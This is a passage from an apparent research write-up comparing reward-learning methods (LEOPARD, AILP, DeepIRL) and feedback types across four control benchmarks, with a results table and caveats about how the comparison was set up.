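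The combination had the highest average on Half-Cheetah and Cliff Walking, but its lead over demonstrations alone was smaller than the statistical error on both tasks. Demonstrations alone had the higher average on Lunar Lander and Ant. Combining the two is therefore a reasonable precaution when it's unclear which source will work, but these results don't show that it beats good demonstrations alone. Adding more types of feedback doesn't always help either. Combining good demonstrations with examples of bad behaviour raised the score on Cliff Walking to 883 but lowered it on Ant to 754.

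The same experiments included AILP and a two-stage baseline, which learned from demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL (DeepIRL) and then continued with comparisons. The table gives the best result for each method across several training settings:

| Method and feedback | Half-Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILP, demonstrations only | −45 | 554 | −100 | 555 |
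| AILP, half of each | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| DeepIRL, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| DeepIRL, then comparisons, half of each | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

Replacing half of the demonstrations with comparisons lowered the score in seven of the eight cases. The exception was AILP on Half-Cheetah, where it barely moved with either kind of data. The two-stage method's large drops on Ant and Lunar Lander are consistent with the concern that a later stage can undo what was learned from the demonstrations, although having fewer demonstrations could also explain part of the drops.

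These scores probably understate what AILP can do, because the researchers tested their own version, which left out the initial exploration stage and the method for choosing informative pairs. They also set the amount of feedback to what LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, which may have favored LEOPARD over the other methods. All the scores come from policies trained alongside the reward, so it remains unknown whether LEOPARD's combined rewards could train a new policy from scratch.
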